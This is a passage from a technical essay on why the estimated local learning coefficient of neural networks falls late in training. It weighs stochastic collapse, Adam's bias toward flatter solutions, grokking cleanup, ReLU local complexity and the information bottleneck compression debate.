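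The gradient for u is proportional to gx + b, and the gradients for g and b are proportional to u. When u, g and b are all zero, all three gradients are zero for every batch, so these values form an invariant set. Setting only the gain g to zero doesn't create an invariant set, because the next batch can move g away from zero if u is nonzero.

With b = 0, a noisy batch that changes u by ηrg, for some random number r, changes g by ηru. This multiplies the sum u + g by 1 + ηr and the difference u − g by 1 − ηr. Each is multiplied by a random factor, as in the example above, and if both shrink to zero, so do u and g. Chen and colleagues prove that noise can cause this collapse in a single neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, which is almost the same arrangement. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025), which writes each weight of a network as a product of several factors, proves that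 once all the factors reach zero, SGD leaves them there.

The final layer of the regression model fits this account fairly well. Its gains and unembedding weights shrink together, and its biases spread out for a time before returning to small values. Stochastic collapse should also remove weak signals first, so the loss could stay nearly the same.

Stochastic collapse explains the earlier layers less well. In the layer normalization before the first attention layer, each coordinate feeds 192 weights. These weights, along with the coordinate's gain and bias, would all have to reach zero, so the parameters could leave the set where they are all zero in 194 directions. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) shows that if noise is equally strong in every direction leading away from such a set, it can trap the weights by itself only when there is a single such direction. With more directions,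 a random step is more likely to lead outward, and weight decay or an inward slope in the loss is needed to keep the weights in the set. This makes stochastic collapse harder in these layers but doesn't rule it out, because the noise in a real network is not equally strong in all directions.

The biases are a second problem. Hoogland and colleagues found that the biases in the earlier layers spread out widely as the gains collapse, although their average stays near zero. If the large biases belong to the coordinates whose gains have vanished, those coordinates are not approaching the invariant set. Comparing the gains, biases and outgoing weights at each coordinate would show whether this is the case. The question matters because a vanished gain could lower the LLC most in the earlier layers.

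Symmetry might also explain falls in estimated complexity in networks without layer normalization, such as some of the sorting transformers. An attention head's value and output matrices multiply each other, so flipping the signs of both leaves the head's output unchanged. Chen and colleagues give formal results for ordinary feed-forward networks. They expect much of the theory to carry over to transformers, but note that residual connections make the conditions for an invariant set stricter.

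### Adam instead of SGD

This theory is hard to apply to the regression model mainly because it concerns SGD, whereas Hoogland and colleagues used the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In SGD, the steps shrink as u and g approach zero because their gradients shrink. Adam's division largely cancels this effect, so the steps can stay about the same size until the weights are extremely small.

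Under Adam, weights that are all zero still stay at zero because their gradients are exactly zero, but it no longer follows that noise pulls nearby weights to zero. Ziyin, citing earlier work, states that Adam-type optimizers also converge to such points, so collapse under Adam is plausible. However, we cannot use the SGD threshold to determine whether the regression model's learning rate was high enough.

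Results on Adam suggest a different mechanism. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) studies training after it has reached a connected set of solutions with equally low loss. Noise repeatedly moves the network slightly off this set, and the slope of the loss brings it back. Over many steps, these small movements add up to a drift along the set towards flatter solutions.

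The kind of flatness that training favours depends on the optimizer. When the labels are noisy, SGD drifts towards solutions with a low Hessian trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. Adam instead lowers the sum of the square roots of those curvatures. The regression task has noisy labels, but the theorem also assumes a constant learning rate and a set of exact minima.

Square roots favor solutions that concentrate curvature in a few weights. Suppose that all 64 residual coordinates carry the same signal, scaled to have variance 1, and that the products u_i g_i must add up to 1. The model could set every u and g to 1/8, or it could use one coordinate and set the other 126 weights to zero.

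| Solution | Sum of curvatures (SGD) | Sum of square roots (Adam) | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 coordinates share the signal | 4 | 22.6 | 1/2 |
| One coordinate carries it all | 4 | 2.8 | 1/2 |

SGD's measure is the same for both solutions, but Adam's is eight times lower for the one that uses a single coordinate. This drift could therefore explain why the regression model comes to base its prediction on a handful of coordinates. It wouldn't explain a fall in the LLC, which is the same for both solutions because the coordinates are redundant. So the collapse of the final gains and the fall in the LLC may have different causes.

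Li and colleagues found that Adam prefers only some kinds of simplicity. In linear models whose coefficients are built from products of individual weights, Adam recovered sparse solutions from less data than SGD needed. In deep matrix factorization, where the simple solutions have low rank, it did no better than SGD. This counts against the drift as an explanation for a loss of rank in the embedding or attention layers.

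The theory might also help explain the curvature measurements in LR4. The trace of the Hessian was rising then, which is hard to reconcile with a drift towards a lower trace. But Adam's measure, the sum of the square roots of the curvatures, could still have been falling. For example, if four weights have curvature 4 each, the trace is 16 and the sum of square roots is 8. If instead one weight has curvature 25 and the rest have none, the trace rises to 25 but the sum drops to 5. Computing this sum at the saved checkpoints would test the idea without new training.

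### The learning rate and the timing

A slow drift would explain why simplification comes after learning. Li and colleagues note that reaching the set of good solutions takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while moving along that set takes a number proportional to 1/η². At the regression model's peak learning rate of 0.003, these quantities are about 330 and 110,000. They aren't predictions for LR2 or LR4, because the unknown constants in front of them could be large. But the scaling implies that halving the learning rate should double the number of steps the model needs to learn the task and quadruple the number it needs to simplify.

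Stochastic collapse would instead explain the timing by the rising learning rate, which was at less than a fifth of its peak when LR3 began and at about half when LR4 began. A higher rate raises the threshold below which the network loses a pattern, so patterns it learned in LR2 could disappear in LR3 and LR4.

When the learning rate comes down again, the invariant set should start to repel the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that the weights take longer to escape the closer they have come to zero. The estimated LLC of the regression model kept falling for 70,000 steps after the learning rate peaked, then rose by only 3.56 in LR5. This is compatible with a slow escape, but also with a simplification that had simply finished.

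Results for one learning-rate schedule may not carry over to another. *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves this for Adam in a class of models trained with losses that have exponential tails, such as those for classification. When the learning rate decays strongly, Adam is biased toward solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin, under a particular measure of width. Under other schedules, including some with a constant rate, no single quantity describes its bias across all training runs. These theorems don't cover the regression model, which uses squared error, but they are a good reason not to treat Adam's bias as fixed.

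The language model was trained under different conditions again, with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05. Neither setting changed at step 6,500, so neither can explain by itself why LM3 started then. An explanation has to include what the model had learned by that point.

### What would change the fall

Weight decay favours symmetric solutions because, if two parameter settings are mirror images with the same loss, the point halfway between them has a smaller norm. Ziyin proves that with enough weight decay, every minimum is its own mirror image. The regression model had no weight decay, so symmetry could simplify it only through noise or through the loss itself. In Ziyin's experiments, SGD with a high learning rate and no weight decay still found sparse solutions in one model and low-rank solutions in another. These structures disappeared completely when Ziyin removed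 the symmetry.

The accounts make different predictions for a new training run.

| Account | More gradient noise | Higher learning rate | Added weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | no direct effect | no direct effect | changes only a constant term, if it acts as a fixed prior |
| Saddle-to-saddle learning without noise | not covered | same rises in fewer steps | smaller or missing rises, but no falls |
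| Stochastic collapse | more weights collapse | more weights collapse | more weights collapse |
| Slow drift under Adam | no drift without noise | drift takes fewer steps | adds a separate pull towards zero |

Adding weight decay would be the least informative change because it could itself cause a collapse. A more useful test would reduce the noise by restarting the regression model from the checkpoint at step 40,000 with the same learning rates but much larger batches. If the estimated LLC fell as before, neither stochastic collapse nor the noisy drift could be the main cause. If the fall shrank or disappeared, a run with the original batch size and the learning rate held at its value from step 40,000 would help distinguish the two mechanisms. Under stochastic collapse, patterns that survived at that rate should continue to survive, whereas the drift should continue more slowly.

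Removing the symmetries would test their role more directly. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) describes a method that removes every discrete symmetry, including unknown ones, from the loss of a network of any architecture. If a regression transformer trained this way kept its gains and its estimated LLC still fell, something other than sign flips or interchangeable neurons would have to explain the fall.

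## How does a fall compare with the cleanup phase of grokking?

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves on them. The improvement comes during the cleanup phase, when the network loses the components it had used to memorize its training data. LR3 and LR4 are only partly like cleanup. The estimated LLC falls during these stages, as it does during grokking, but the regression model trained on new sequences at every step, so it had no training set to memorize, and its test loss barely changed during the falls. LR3 and LR4 have more in common with what happens after grokking, when the estimated LLC can keep falling although accuracy has stopped changing.

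### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out in detail what one grokking network learns. Its task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The model had four attention heads and 512 hidden units but no layer normalization. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the data.

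The finished network adds numbers by rotation. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number that sets the frequency. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and perceptron layers combine these with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the sine and cosine for a + b.
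3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Whole turns don't change an angle, so adding angles gives the remainder automatically. At frequency 14, the numbers 100 and 50 lie at 0.389 and 0.195 of a turn. These add up to 0.584, which is the position of 37. One frequency would not be enough, because the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. But 45 scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the scores across frequencies rules it out.

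Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The rest of the output was therefore still slightly harmful after grokking.

### Three phases

Knowing which frequencies the network ends up using, the researchers could return to earlier checkpoints and follow the two solutions separately. They used four measures:

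- For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output. This loss is low once the Fourier circuit works well by itself.
- For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data. This loss is low as long as memorization alone can fit the training pairs.
- The Gini coefficient shows how unevenly the weights are spread over all the frequencies. It is 0 if every frequency has the same share and close to 1 if a few have almost everything.
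- The sum of squared weights is the quantity that weight decay pushes down.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, when the Gini coefficient also rises sharply.

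Surprisingly, the general circuit forms well before the network performs well on new pairs. During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat but the excluded loss rises, so the network is relying less on memorization and more on the Fourier circuit. The restricted loss starts falling before the test loss does, which suggests that the memorizing components are worsening predictions on new pairs. The test loss drops once those components are gone.

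### Why weight decay removes the memorizing circuit

Nanda and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. At each step, it multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. The learning rate was 0.001 and the decay setting was 1, so the factor was 0.999. If the loss gradient doesn't counteract this decay, a weight halves about every 700 epochs and shrinks to 1% of its starting size over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup.

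But while the network is still memorizing, the loss does maintain those weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) credits Vikrant Varma and colleagues with a 2023 account of why the Fourier circuit displaces those weights. The account is based on efficiency, the ratio between the size of a network's outputs and the size of its parameters. The more efficient circuit produces equally confident predictions with smaller weights.

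As an invented example, suppose the correct answer needs a score of 10 and the two circuits' contributions add up. The memorizing circuit needs 4 units of squared weight for each unit of score, and the Fourier circuit needs 1. The total squared weight is 40 if the memorizing circuit provides the whole score, 25 if the circuits split it evenly, and 10 if the Fourier circuit provides it all. Each unit of score that moves to the Fourier circuit, including the last, reduces the total by 3, so weight decay favours removing the memorizing circuit completely.

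The memorization is removed completely because each circuit's output is a product of weights in several layers. If two factors u and v have the product s, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2s, so the weight penalty is proportional to the score. The total penalty is then lowest when the more efficient circuit produces the whole score. In a model with a single layer of weights, the penalty would grow with the square of the score, and some memorization would remain. For example, if the penalty were 4m² for a memorization score of m and f² for a score of f from the other circuit, the lowest total penalty for a combined score of 10 would be at m = 2 and f = 8.

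Memorizing a larger training set requires the network to store more pairs, whereas the same five frequencies work for every pair. This fits another finding by Nanda and colleagues, that with enough training data the delay disappears and the training and test losses drop together.

The experiments with weaker regularization also support the account. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and the networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regularization. However, *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) reports that a two-layer network generalized without weight decay when its weights started at eight times their usual size and their overall norm was held constant. A fixed norm also limits the total weight available to the two circuits, so they may compete in a similar way.

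### Complexity without knowing the algorithm

The restricted and excluded losses are useful only for a network whose algorithm is known. DeMoss and colleagues instead measured how far they could compress a network. At each checkpoint, they simplified the weights as much as they could while keeping the loss within a chosen tolerance, then compressed the result and recorded the compressed size. This size is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the simplified network.

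The compressed size rose as the networks memorized modular arithmetic and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, it rose and stayed high, and those networks never generalized. The rise and fall appeared with several tolerances, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. However, some of the regularized networks were trained with a method that directly penalizes the effective dimension of the weights, so their fall is partly a result of that penalty.

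Compressed size corresponds to the total number of bits needed to specify the weights at one loss tolerance, so unlike the LLC, it can fall when only the curvature of the loss drops. For example, if the loss is quadratic in d directions and its curvature drops by a factor of four in each, the weights take d fewer bits to specify, but the LLC doesn't change.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, measured complexity without using the loss. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and replaced each weight with one of four values, depending on its quartile within its layer. They then split the weight matrices into four-by-four blocks. Each distinct block gets a complexity score from a table, where patterns that many small computer programs produce have low scores. A block that occurs 1,000 times adds only about 10 bits more to the total than one that occurs once.

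This measure stayed high while the network memorized, between steps 100 and 1,000. It fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalize, and was at its lowest by step 100,000. Shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor would not change the measure, so the fall reflects more than smaller weights. But the measure can differ sharply from the LLC. If a layer has no effect on the output, random weights in it still count as highly complex, even though the loss does not constrain them.

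Zhang and colleagues found that skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on the final accuracy, and that the embeddings had changed from a disordered cloud into a ring. So grokking networks lose dimensions as well as memorized answers, much as the regression model does. *Less is More* (2025) also suggests this. It measures how many dimensions a network's internal representations fill locally, using addition modulo 197. In the runs that grokked, the number rose early in training and then dropped. In the two runs with the least training data, which did not grok, it rose and then stayed mostly flat.

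A measure based on groups of neurons shows a similar pattern. Clauw and colleagues tracked synergy, the information that neurons carry jointly beyond what they carry separately, and redundancy, the information they share. As test accuracy rose, synergy fell and redundancy increased. The researchers interpret this as compression, in which the network drops unnecessary interactions. With stronger weight decay, both measures changed little after the test loss had settled.

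### When the estimated LLC falls

The first LLC estimates for a grokking task came from a weekend hackathon. In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) trained small networks without attention to add modulo p. They trained others on a random operation in which the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. A network can only memorize such an operation because there is no rule to discover.

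The estimated LLC grew in proportion to p in networks that generalized and roughly with p² in networks that memorized. For small p, the estimate for memorizing networks was almost equal to the number of memorized examples plus a constant. Memorizing networks also had higher estimates than generalizing networks of the same design. This is what one would expect if the estimated LLC falls when a network switches from memorizing to generalizing, although the estimates came from separate networks at the end of training.

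Panickssery and Vaintrob then estimated the LLC at 25 checkpoints during the training of networks that generalized. The estimates closely followed performance on unseen pairs, even though they were computed using only the training data. They changed while the test loss was falling, after the training loss had settled. To reduce the error from checkpoints that weren't at a minimum, the researchers kept the sampler from moving along its initial gradient.

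A much larger set of runs shows the timing more clearly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* averages the LLC curve over 100 seeds for a two-layer network that adds modulo 53. The estimated LLC peaked before test accuracy jumped and fell during the jump. It kept falling after training and test accuracy had both levelled off, until it reached a plateau.

| Measure | Before the test jump | During the jump | After the jump |
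|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size, DeMoss and colleagues | rises to a peak | falls | – |
| Block complexity, Zhang and colleagues | stays high | falls steeply | reaches its lowest level |
| Estimated LLC, *A Basin-Selection Perspective* | rises to a peak | falls | keeps falling, then levels off |
| Hessian trace, *A Basin-Selection Perspective* | rises to a peak | falls | rises |

None of these studies measured the LLC alongside the restricted and excluded losses, so we can't say exactly how the fall lines up with circuit formation and cleanup. The fall clearly overlaps with cleanup, because that is when the test loss drops.

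The theory in the same paper doesn't explain the fall, because its formulas imply a rise. With K hidden neurons, they give an LLC of at most pK/2 for a memorizing solution and give K(3p − 1)/2 for the general solution. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896. The formulas imply a rise partly because the first treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the output weights, whereas the second counts both layers.

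The general solution could have a lower LLC if it used fewer neurons, since K in the formula would then be the number of distinct neurons in use. To get below 27,136, it would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024. The researchers did not establish that it uses so few. They found that the final LLC increased in proportion to the network's width, and took this as evidence that a wider network is not just a small solution with spare neurons. Panickssery and Vaintrob, who used a different kind of network, found that the LLC increased only slightly with size.

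Some evidence also suggests that memorization doesn't always have the higher LLC. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, briefly reports an unpublished test on a regression task with sine waves. A wide network that memorized had a lower LLC than a simple model that used the right waves. The two had different architectures, so the comparison is little evidence of what happens within one network, but it shows that the LLC alone isn't enough to identify memorization. Lakkapragada also trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated the LLC before and after grokking for the 168 that grokked. The aim was to use the change in free energy to predict how long grokking takes. The relationship had the expected direction but was weak, and two estimates per run cannot show when the LLC changed.

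### Could shrinking weights explain the fall?

The estimator could exaggerate the fall in grokking, as it could in the regression model. Because of the localization term, a direction contributes less to the estimate when its curvature is low, and weight decay can lower the curvature without changing the function. For example, the loss (uv − 1)² has a true LLC of 1/2 wherever uv = 1, but weight decay can move the weights from u = 5 and v = 0.2, where the curvature is about 50, to u = v = 1, where it is 4.

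*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the LLC for a small network on addition modulo 53, using γ = 5 and nβ = 2. At these settings, a direction with curvature 2.5 counts for half its full value, and moving from u = 5 and v = 0.2 to u = v = 1 would reduce the estimated contribution from 0.48 to 0.31. Weights shrink throughout circuit formation and cleanup, so similar reductions could occur in many directions at once.

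In *A Basin-Selection Perspective*, the Hessian trace and the estimated LLC fell together during the jump in test accuracy, so lower curvature could account for some of the drop in the estimate. Afterwards, the trace rose while the estimate continued to fall. This later fall is harder to explain by a general loss of curvature, although, as in LR4, many small curvatures could still have been shrinking while a few large ones grew.

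### Why LR3 and LR4 are not cleanup

The main difference is the data. Nanda and colleagues trained their model on the same 3,830 pairs at every epoch, so a component could lower the training loss by storing answers that were useless for other pairs. The regression model trained on fresh data, where the expected training loss equals the test loss, so training had no separate memorizing solution to remove.

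| | Cleanup in Nanda and colleagues | LR3 and LR4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | same pairs at every step | new sequences at every step |
| Weight decay | strong | none |
| Random variation between batches | none | present |
| Layer normalization | none | five layers, four of which lose gains |
| What shrinks | memorizing components and other frequencies | gains, unembedding weights and some singular values |
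| Test loss | drops suddenly | improves by 0.07 and 0.05 |
| Evidence of lower complexity | fewer frequencies and smaller weights | lower estimated LLC |

The causes must also differ. Weight decay drives cleanup, but the regression run didn't use it. The mechanisms that might simplify the regression model rely on noise from differences between training batches, and Nanda and colleagues had no such differences because they used the full training set at every step. A common explanation would have to be more general, for example that training tends to remove whatever does little to lower the training loss. That describes the result in both networks but doesn't explain how training produces it.

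The two cases also differ in test loss. In cleanup, removing components greatly improves predictions on new pairs, because those components were producing wrong answers. In LR3 and LR4 together, the test loss drops only about 5% as much as it does in LR2, so losing components brings no comparable benefit.

A version of the restricted loss could test this. Researchers could take the regression checkpoint from the start of LR3, keep only the coordinates that survive to the end of LR4, and measure the loss on typical sequences. If the loss fell, the other coordinates were interfering, as the memorizing components do in grokking. If it barely changed, they were unused or redundant. If it rose, the model must have moved useful work to the surviving coordinates during the two stages. Repeating the measurement on unusually large inputs, which the model handles worse after these stages, would show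 whether the lost coordinates helped with those inputs.

The estimated LLC can also fall during the reverse of grokking, so a fall alone doesn't show that cleanup is happening. For example, it fell during the late downturn in the larger regression transformers that shifted toward memorizing their tasks.

### A closer match after grokking

The later part of the fall in *A Basin-Selection Perspective* is more like LR3 and LR4, because it comes after the network has finished generalizing. In both networks, curvature and the estimated LLC also fell together at first, and then curvature rose while the estimate kept falling.

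The researchers suggest that weight decay continues to simplify the network after it has generalized, while the directions still in use become sharper. Their settings make this doubtful for some optimizers. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, SGD or AdamW would shrink an unused weight by only one part in a billion per step. Weight decay could have a larger effect with ordinary Adam, because it adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling it. If weight decay was not responsible, noise from the batches of 128 examples may have been, which would strengthen the resemblance to the regression model.

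A transformer with both grokking and layer normalization would allow a more direct comparison. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained one with two layers and about 290,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97. With a weight decay of 1, it grokked on four of six operations. Xu measured curvature by taking two gradient steps in both orders and comparing the results, which would be the same on a flat landscape. The difference started to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized. It also grew, though less, for the two operations the network failed to learn, so rising curvature did not guarantee grokking.

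Xu stopped each run soon after test accuracy reached 98%. Continuing the runs while tracking the estimated LLC and the layer-norm gains would show whether the gains collapse during the jump, afterwards or not at all. A second set of runs could train on all possible pairs, so that there would be no unseen pairs and no delayed generalization. If the estimated LLC still fell late in those runs, the fall would not depend on delayed generalization.

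## How does a fall compare with other simplification late in training?

Researchers using other measures have also seen networks become simpler late in training. In image classifiers, the learned function bends less near the data. In language models, the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) start to vary mainly in a few directions. Some of these changes happen after the network has fitted its data, so they resemble LR3 and LR4. But these measures don't have to change with the LLC, and the studies that introduced them report no LLC estimates. They therefore can't establish whether one process causes all these changes and the falls in the LLC.

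A measure that depends only on the learned function can miss a change in the LLC, because two sets of parameters can compute the same function but have different LLCs, such as 50 and 48 in the matrix example. A measure based on activations can change even when the function and the LLC stay the same.

### Fewer bends near the data

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and a straight line for positive z. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and it bends at the boundaries between them. A boundary lies wherever the input z to some neuron crosses zero. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measure how many boundaries pass close to a data point, and call this the local complexity:

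1. From the data point, take a small step forwards and backwards along each of 25 random perpendicular directions. This gives 50 corner points around it.
2. Pass the corners through the first layer, and count the neurons whose input is positive at some corners and negative at others. The boundary of each of these neurons crosses the neighbourhood.
3. Pass the resulting points on to the next layer and count again, and so on through the network.
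4. Average over about 1,000 data points.

The procedure doesn't use the labels or the loss. In a typical run, local complexity falls at first, rises until the network fits its training data, and then falls again. The first fall depends on the starting weights and disappears when they are large. The late fall appears in many kinds of network. It started around step 10,000 of 100,000 in a network with four layers of 200 neurons that learned to classify 1,000 handwritten digits. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, it came after accuracy on unseen pictures had levelled off. Humayun and colleagues also found it in a small transformer that predicts the next character of Shakespeare and in one that learns modular addition.

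Exact maps of two-dimensional slices through the input space show that, during the late fall in complexity, the function's bends gather along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, rather than disappearing. The function becomes smoother around the data and changes more sharply between the classes.

A single neuron shows when such a move would lower the LLC. Suppose the neuron computes u·max(0, wx + b) from one input x, with w positive, and fits the target exactly. The output depends on the three weights only through the slope, uw, and the position of the bend, −b/w. As long as data lie on both sides of the bend, these two numbers contribute 1 to the LLC, wherever the bend is. Local complexity is higher when the bend is in a crowded stretch of data than when it is in a sparse gap between two classes, but the LLC is 1 in both cases. The LLC falls to 0 only if the bend moves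 past the last data point, because the neuron is then switched off for all the data and the three weights are free to vary.

Like LR3 and LR4, the late fall in local complexity does not need weight decay. The networks had none, except for the digit classifiers, which had a weight decay of 0.01. More weight decay could delay or hasten the late fall, depending on the amount.

Noise between batches might explain the fall in the regression transformer, but evidence from a ResNet18 counts against it in image classifiers. When the researchers raised the ResNet18's batch size from 64 to 512, the gain in robustness that accompanies the late fall came sooner. Larger batches have less noise, so they would be expected to delay the fall if noise caused it.

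Humayun and colleagues don't know why the bends move so late. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, provide some theory, though not of the timing. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and define local complexity as the expected density of boundaries, averaged over the data. It is approximately a sum over neurons of

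E[‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x))],

where z(x) is the neuron's input before its bias, ∇z(x) is the gradient of z with respect to the network's input, and ρ is the density of the neuron's noisy threshold. The formula counts only neurons that can affect the output at x. A neuron adds a lot if its input is often near the threshold and changes quickly from one data point to the next.

The local rank LR_l of layer l is the number of independent directions in which its features move when the network's input moves slightly, averaged over the data. Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity is at most a constant times Σ √LR_l. If the local rank of every layer dropped from 100 to 25 and the constant stayed the same, this upper limit would halve. In a network that learned to map one set of Gaussian variables to another, local rank and local complexity both dropped suddenly late in training. On other data, local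 rank changed in a more complicated way.

They also prove an upper bound on local complexity that depends on the smallest weights able to compute the function, and find that networks trained with more weight decay usually have lower local complexity. Weight decay may therefore contribute to the late fall, but it can't explain the fall in runs trained without it. They leave open how local complexity changes during training.

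Their definition shares a weakness with the LLC estimator, because both disturb the network by a finite amount. Halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the function and the true LLC unchanged. But this rescaling cuts the neuron's contribution to local complexity by almost half if the noise added to the bias is large compared with the neuron's usual input.

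### Activations can compress while the LLC stays the same

Consider a network that has to copy two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1. It uses two separate paths:

y₁ = u₁w₁x₁ and y₂ = u₂w₂x₂.

The hidden activations are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and the loss is (u₁w₁ − 1)² + (u₂w₂ − 1)². All four weights start at 1. Then w₂ gradually shrinks to 0.1 while u₂ rises to 10, so that their product is always 1. The output never changes and the loss stays at zero. Each path contributes 1/2 to the LLC throughout, for a total of 1.

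The activations do change. At the start they vary equally in two directions, but by the end the second direction has only a hundredth of the variance of the first. One way to express this is the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the share of the variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. It equals 2 when two directions have equal shares, and approaches 1 as one of them takes over. Another is the mutual information between the activations and the input, which is the number of bits that the activations reveal about the input. To make this finite, suppose that someone reads each activation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

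| | All weights 1 | w₂ = 0.1, u₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the activations | 2 | 1.06 |
| Information about the input, in bits | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 4 | 200 |
| True LLC | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated LLC with the regression model's settings | 0.95 | 0.98 |

By both activation measures, the network has compressed its input a great deal. The estimated LLC rises slightly because the loss has become more sharply curved, so the localization term hides less of the second path. Activations could therefore compress during a stage when the estimated LLC rises.

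### The disputed compression phase

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) popularized the idea that networks first fit and then compress. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked each hidden layer T's mutual information with the input X, I(T;X), and with the correct label Y, I(T;Y). In a short first phase, both rose as the network's error fell. In a much longer second phase, the layers lost information about the input. The theory that grew out of this work holds that the random movement of SGD causes the compression, and that compression is why deep networks generalize.

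Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron applied tanh, which levels off at −1 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and saw the same compression. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the ReLU layers' information about the input increased and did not fall. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using another method to estimate information.

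Their explanation starts from the fact that these networks add no noise to their activations. The exact activations therefore usually carry infinite information about a continuous input, and researchers get a finite number only by rounding the activations into bins or adding noise. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Goldfeld and colleagues with a similar point, that the 2017 plots show information about binned activations rather than the activations themselves.

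Saxe and colleagues illustrate the effect of binning with one hidden neuron that computes tanh(wx) from a Gaussian input x with variance 1. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, the binned activation carries about 2.6 bits of information when w = 0.1, 4.9 bits when w = 1 and 1.2 bits when w = 100. At w = 100, nearly all activations fall in the two outermost bins, so the binned value indicates little more than the sign of x. The exact activation still determines x, even though binning makes the neuron appear to have discarded most of its input. If ReLU replaces tanh, the information keeps growing with w because ReLU has no upper limit.

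The LLC doesn't rise and fall in this way. If an output weight v multiplies the neuron and the network fits its target exactly, the LLC is 1 at all three values of w, because the network's output depends separately on v and w. Saturation makes the output less sensitive to w, but the output still depends on it. A hard attention pattern has much the same effect on sensitivity to the query and key weights.

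Saxe and colleagues also tested whether noise between batches causes the compression. Training on the full data set at every step, which removes this noise, produced about as much compression as SGD. Linear networks could generalize without compressing at all. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, hidden layers did lose information about them, but this happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase. Losing irrelevant information is closer to the ordinary meaning of simplification, but its timing is the opposite of that in LR3 and LR4.

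*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) notes that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' method of estimating mutual information, and reports that both phases appeared again. The result therefore depends on the estimator as well as the activation function.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, revive the claim for grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 96 and on multiplication in S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The feedforward layers used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that levels off on only one side, and there was no weight decay. On division, the training error almost vanished by about step 5,000, but the network did not generalize fully until about step 100,000. Information about the input peaked when test accuracy began to improve, and stopped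 falling when it reached its highest value. On S₅, the peak came later, at around step 100,000, again as generalization began.

Using GeLU partly answers the objection about tanh, since GeLU neurons can't saturate at both ends. But de Mello Koch and Ghosh don't explain what binning or noise they used to get finite values, and that choice can produce or hide compression. They also show matching times in only two tasks, and they don't vary the amount of compression to see whether generalization changes too.

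Even if the compression is real, it is more like grokking's cleanup than like LR3 and LR4, because it comes with a large improvement on unseen examples. Still, the experiment is an example of late simplification without weight decay, and its transformer is small enough for researchers to estimate the LLC at the same checkpoints.

### How many dimensions language models use

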